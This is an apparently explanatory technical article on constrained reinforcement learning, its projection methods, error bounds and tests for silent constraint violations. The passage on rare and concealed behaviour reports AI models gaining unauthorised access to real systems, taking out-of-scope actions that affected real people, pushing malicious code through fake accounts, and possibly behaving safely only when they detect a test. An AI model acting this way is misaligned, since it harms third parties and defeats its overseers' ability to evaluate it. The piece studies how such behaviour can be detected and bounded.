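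The two robots that meet in a corridor collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. If they keep left with independent probabilities a and b, they collide with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Suppose the limit on this probability is 0.1. The policies (0, 0) and (1, 1) never lead to a collision, but every path between them crosses the line a + b = 1, where the collision probability is at least 0.5. If the robots start by keeping right and keeping left would be faster, a method that stays within the limit throughout training will never reach the faster policy.

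Even a connected set may not be enough, because SCPO also requires every update to improve the objective. In the canister problem, let the reward be 2p + q and start from (0, 1). Training reaches (0.2, 1), with a reward of 1.4, and stops. The policy (1, 0.2) is also safe and earns 2.2. A safe path connects the two policies, but the reward has to fall along it before rising.

Methods that learn the dynamics face a somewhat different obstacle. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw many plausible models of the robot's dynamics and accept a policy only if it is safe in all of them. This allows jumps between distant policies, so a gap in weight space doesn't matter by itself. But the robot must be able to learn that a new policy is safe by running policies it already trusts. For example, if it can learn about a bridge only by driving over it,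 the bridge stays off limits. Vignola and colleagues note that the set of certified policies may therefore not grow enough to include the best one. Their method deliberately seeks informative runs, and they prove that it finds a near-optimal policy in finitely many episodes, under assumptions that include a known bound on the model's error and an initial safe policy.

### Which replacement to use

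The choice depends mainly on what the engineer can write down or measure.

| What is available | Suitable replacement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A formula for a convex set | None needed: exact projection, in a filter or a network layer | Computing time |
| A formula in a few dimensions, with a few obstacles | Several convex pieces | Jumps between pieces |
| A formula in many dimensions, for a set without holes | A learned map | Longer corrections |
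| A formula for a set with holes, too complex to divide | Bisection from a predicted interior point | Possibly much longer corrections |
| Safe demonstrations and features in which costs are linear | Convex hull | Little improvement on the demonstrators |
| A safe starting policy and a way to test others | A local region | No access to separate safe regions |

Splitting the safe set into convex pieces is usually the best choice for a known constraint in two or three dimensions, such as keeping clear of a post. A single piece is enough if the robot never needs to be on the other side. If jumping between pieces would be dangerous, a rule that always passes on the same side is safer than choosing the nearest piece.

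For a behavioural requirement on a large language model, such as refusing to help with weapons, none of these options gives a real guarantee. Nobody has a formula for such a requirement that could be divided into pieces or used to test a learned map, and nobody has shown that harm is linear in any known features. The local region comes closest, because the aligned model could serve as the safe start and the computation needed for SCPO's projection hardly depends on the number of weights. But the safety basins described earlier have abrupt edges, so a value of ℓ measured well inside a basin would be a poor guide to its edge. In practice, the method would mean making short updates and rejecting any that fail a safety test, which is still worth doing, although the reliability of the result depends on the test.

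Some requirements on a language model are much easier to enforce because they restrict a few numbers in its output, such as the size of a payment or the dose of a drug. Software can project those numbers exactly onto the allowed values, whatever the rest of the network computes.

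## Checking for violations the projection does not report

An exact projection guarantees only that the result satisfies the constraint as encoded in the software. A silent violation occurs when the software reports that its constraint holds while the policy breaks the true one. This can happen if the surrogate constraint differs from the true one, the software estimates the cost from too few runs, a learned cost or safety classifier is wrong, or deployment differs from the test conditions.

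### How the errors add up

All four errors can affect the canister robot at once. It picks up a canister with probability p and opens it with probability q, and the expected harm pq must not exceed 0.2. Suppose training starts from p = q = 0.3 and raises both probabilities equally until PCPO's surrogate reaches the limit. The cost model misses one opening in ten, and the latest batch of runs underestimates the current harm by 0.01. Training stops at about p = q = 0.54. In deployment, a tenth of the canisters that the robot means to keep closed come open anyway.

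| Quantity | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Estimate that the projection uses | 0.200 |
| Surrogate without the sampling error | 0.210 |
| Learned cost of the new policy | 0.261 |
| True harm in test conditions | 0.290 |
| True harm in deployment | 0.315 |

The software reports that the policy meets the limit exactly, but the harm in deployment is more than 50% above it. The surrogate causes the largest gap, 0.051, because it ignores the product of the two increases. Smaller steps would remove that gap but none of the others. If the policy moved in tiny steps and stopped when the estimate reached 0.2, its harm in deployment would still be about 0.26.

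These errors all have the same sign, but in other cases they can cancel out. A close match between one policy's reported and true costs therefore doesn't show that each error is small.

### What PCPO's bound permits

Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the error from PCPO's surrogate. If the current policy satisfies the cost limit d, the expected cost after one update with KL projection is at most

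d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

The new policy's actions in each state have an average cost advantage, and ε is the largest absolute value of this average over all states.

The step size δ was 0.0001 for every task in their main comparison. The permitted excess depends heavily on the discount factor γ:

| Discount γ | Permitted excess over the limit | Tasks in the paper | Cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 140ε | None | |
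| 0.995 | 563ε | Circle and Gather | 0.1 to 10 |
| 0.999 | 14,128ε | Grid and Bottleneck | 0 |

If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost at γ = 0.995 cannot exceed 200, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.36. On the point-mass version of Circle, where the limit is 5, ε must be below 0.009 for the bound to rule out a cost of twice the limit.

This makes the bound look a little looser than it is, because ε also shrinks as the update gets smaller. The old policy's actions have an average advantage of zero in every state, so ε comes entirely from the change in action probabilities. If the KL divergence between the two policies is at most δ in every state, Pinsker's inequality gives ε ≤ √(2δ)A, where A is the largest absolute cost advantage of any action. The permitted excess is then 2δγA/(1 − γ)², or about 8A at γ = 0.995. With A = 1, that is still more than the limit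 on Circle. And PCPO's trust region caps only the average divergence over visited states, so the policy can change much more in a state it rarely visits.

The theorem also assumes exact advantages and an exact projection onto a closed convex set. If the current policy is already over the limit by b, a second theorem replaces δ with δ + b²/(2a·H⁻¹a). In the earlier example with two weights, a violation of 0.5 makes the bound 3.7 times as large for the same ε.

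The measured violations were far smaller than the bound allows. Yang and colleagues report that PCPO was the only method to learn constraint-satisfying policies across all the tasks, though with slightly more violation on the two traffic tasks. The measurements are much better evidence about these tasks than the bound is, but they are averages over five simulated training runs and don't cover the worst case. The bound is mainly useful for showing how risk scales. For a fixed ε, cutting the step size to a quarter halves the permitted excess, and raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by about 100.

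### What a clean test establishes

If a policy violates its constraint in a fraction p of independent runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. If one run contains a violation, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and showing the same limit takes about 4,700 runs.

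Training batches in safe reinforcement learning are often much too small to show that a policy rarely violates its constraint. On Grid, PCPO collected 10,000 steps per update in runs of 400 steps, which is 25 runs. Even if a batch contains no violations, the policy could still violate the constraint in 11% of runs. Counting the 10,000 steps as independent trials would be wrong, because steps in the same run depend on each other.

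A small batch of test runs can also underestimate an expected cost. If each red fruit has a cost of 1, the robot that collects fifty on one run in a hundred and none on the others has an expected cost of 0.5, but there is an 82% chance that 20 test runs will all have zero cost. To turn a bound on the violation rate into a bound on expected cost, an engineer also needs a cap on the cost of a single run.

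The formula holds only if the policy was fixed before the test. Suppose a developer tests twenty policies on 3,000 fresh runs each, and every policy violates the constraint slightly more than 0.1% of the time. Each has about a 5% chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the list of candidates is fixed, the developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% by twenty, which only doubles the requirement to about 6,000 clean runs per policy.

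Optimising against the test runs is worse, because the number of candidates is practically unlimited. A network that trains on 3,000 fixed starting positions can learn to be safe only when it starts from those positions, so a clean record on them doesn't bound the violation rate from others. SCPO has a version of this problem. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to the hand-picked scenarios of Cao and colleagues, because they are not random draws from deployment and every update uses the same ones.

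Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times, used ten episodes to choose one version of the policy from each run, and then tested that version on 1,000 separate episodes. All 10,000 test episodes were safe with their method, which bounds the average violation rate of its ten policies at 0.03% under the test conditions. The bound for any one policy is looser, at 0.3%. They also report the lowest safety rate among the ten policies, which would reveal a single bad policy that the average might hide.

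### Errors in the cost itself

More runs do not help if the cost function measures the wrong thing. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) audits VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its safety cost included a spurious penalty for succeeding at the task. Earlier audits missed the penalty because they checked success rates and rewards. The paper traced the effect by scoring the same recorded runs with different versions of the evaluation code. This error makes good policies look unsafe rather than hiding violations, but it would still distort a projection, because a policy could easily reduce its cost by failing at the task.

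A constraint can also be so easy to satisfy that policies meet it without the projection. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) looks for such cases among constraints written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One of its tests checks whether a hazard on a map restricts the policy or whether every policy would avoid it anyway. A simple control is to train a policy without the constraint. If that policy never violates the constraint either, the projected policy's perfect record is no evidence that the projection works.

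Some papers also use "solved" or "certified" in a weaker sense than readers might assume. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of industrial planning problems, counts a problem as solved to "reasonable optimality" if the reward is within 35% of the best possible and the average violation is below 25. It separately flags algorithms whose results differ significantly between training and evaluation. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which covers learning from recorded data, gives a statistical guarantee that limits how much unsafe data enters the training set. The trained policy can still behave unsafely, so the paper reports the policy's safety separately from the guarantee.

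Learned cost estimates add further errors. PCPO trains a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost, and combines its predictions with recorded costs to estimate advantages. Yang and colleagues gave recorded costs full weight on the point-mass tasks and Bottleneck. With this setting, critic errors add noise but no systematic bias if the runs are complete. On the ant tasks and Grid, they halved the weight of recorded costs with every step into the future. A cost recorded ten steps after an action then has about a thousandth of its full weight, so the estimate relies on the critic to predict such delayed costs. If the critic does not predict a delayed hazard, the projection corrects the policy in the wrong direction.

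*CSPO* also uses a critic to set the direction of its updates, but it adjusts its multiplier according to the recorded cost. A violation that persists in the recorded runs therefore strengthens the penalty even if the critic misses it. This does not help if the cost function itself is wrong.

Optimisation makes errors in a learned cost worse, even if they average out to zero. Suppose ten responses from a language model all have a true harm of 1, and the cost model's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the ten predictions will average 0.23, because choosing the lowest favours responses whose harm the model underestimates. With a thousand responses, the lowest prediction averages about −0.6, but the true harm is still 1. Constrained training does something similar on a much larger scale, and the reward adds pressure towards responses that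 are both harmful and useful to the person asking.

*Reward Auditor* (2025) tests reward models, networks that score responses and often serve as the learned objective or cost in training. It finds them generally fragile on safety questions, and for some models the risk measured on one benchmark is several times that measured on another. A cost model can therefore look adequate on one test set and be unreliable on the next. These tests measure how well the models judge fixed responses, not how far a policy can drift while training against them. The steering experiments described earlier come closer to measuring that drift. The more accurate classifier was worse at steering, which suggests that a cost model can score well on fixed examples and still fail when a policy is optimised against it.

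### Rare and concealed behaviour

An operator may want a language model never to break into a computer system without permission. Whether a test can establish this depends on how often the model would break in and whether the test would detect it.

Frequent violations are easy to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test of its model Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which the model had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is roughly 11% to 35%, but it applies only to the conditions of this test, in which the model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

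Rarer incidents are harder to find, even in a company's own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, and staff noticed that set only while preparing material for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

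If a search detects a violation with probability s, finding none in n transcripts bounds the violation rate at about 3/(sn) rather than 3/n. If s is unknown, the search gives no bound. Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence about s, because a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. That calculation also assumes that the four are typical and that nobody designed the search with them in mind.

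Concealment is a more basic problem. Suppose one model is always safe, and another is safe when it detects a test and unsafe otherwise. If the second model detects every test, no number of test runs can distinguish the two. This possibility already complicates real evaluations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

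Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Misalignment means goals or behaviour that conflict with the developers' intentions. The report bases this conclusion on experience with earlier models, the company's training methods, and an alignment assessment. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

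In October 2026, METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agree that the risk of catastrophic harm is probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited. They give less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They do not claim that anyone has measured whether the models belong to the safety set.

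The review is fairly weak evidence. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it is an expert judgement and not an independent measurement. Anthropic could also have vetoed it, although the company redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. But METR (2026) had already raised the concern in March, when it reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model might have recognised the tests.

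Tests can prove that a model is outside a behavioural safety set, and they can bound the rate of frequent, visible violations. They cannot currently establish that the model is inside the set when violations may be rare or concealed. Restricting what the model can reach is often more reliable, because software can check the restriction directly. AISI, for example, no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

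### A checking procedure

For violations that a test can detect, an engineer can make the following checks in order.

1. Run the policy after each projection and measure its true cost. The difference from the cost that the projection predicted shows the combined error of the surrogate, the sampling and any learned cost. If halving the step cuts the gap to about a quarter, the surrogate is probably responsible. If using four times as many runs roughly halves the gap, the cause is probably sampling. Scoring the same recorded runs with the learned cost and the true cost isolates the error in the learned cost. The final policy needs a separate test on fresh runs, with the number of runs chosen in advance.

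2. Test midpoints between safe policies. Average two policies that have passed the first check, in the coordinates that the projection uses, and run the result. An unsafe midpoint rules out convexity and every guarantee that assumes it, but it doesn't show that the current policy is unsafe. Each midpoint needs enough runs of its own, about 300 clean ones for a rate below 1%.

3. Restart the projection from several nearby points. An exact Euclidean projection onto a convex set never moves two points farther apart, so one pair that separates reveals a non-convex set or a faulty solver. In the canister problem, the policies (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) are 0.014 apart, but their nearest safe policies are 0.65 apart. This test doesn't work for KL projection, which can separate policies even on a convex set. With several constraints, restarting with the constraints in a different order can also expose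 a cycle.

4. Log how far each projection moves the policy and every step at which no solution exists. A growing distance means that the reward keeps pushing the policy out of the safety set and that the tangent approximation is becoming less reliable. A distance that is always zero suggests that the constraint is too easy or that the code never applies it. At an infeasible step, the log should record what the software did instead, because the projection's guarantee doesn't cover it. Two measures from *CSPO* are useful here: how often the policy violates the constraint during training, and how long it takes to become safe again.

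5. Measure constraints that training never used. These could include a second classifier trained on different data, new attacks on a language model, or a type of harm that the original cost leaves out. If the enforced cost stays low while the held-out cost rises, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the cost. Once a developer changes the policy in response to a held-out result, that constraint has become part of training, and the next check needs a new one.
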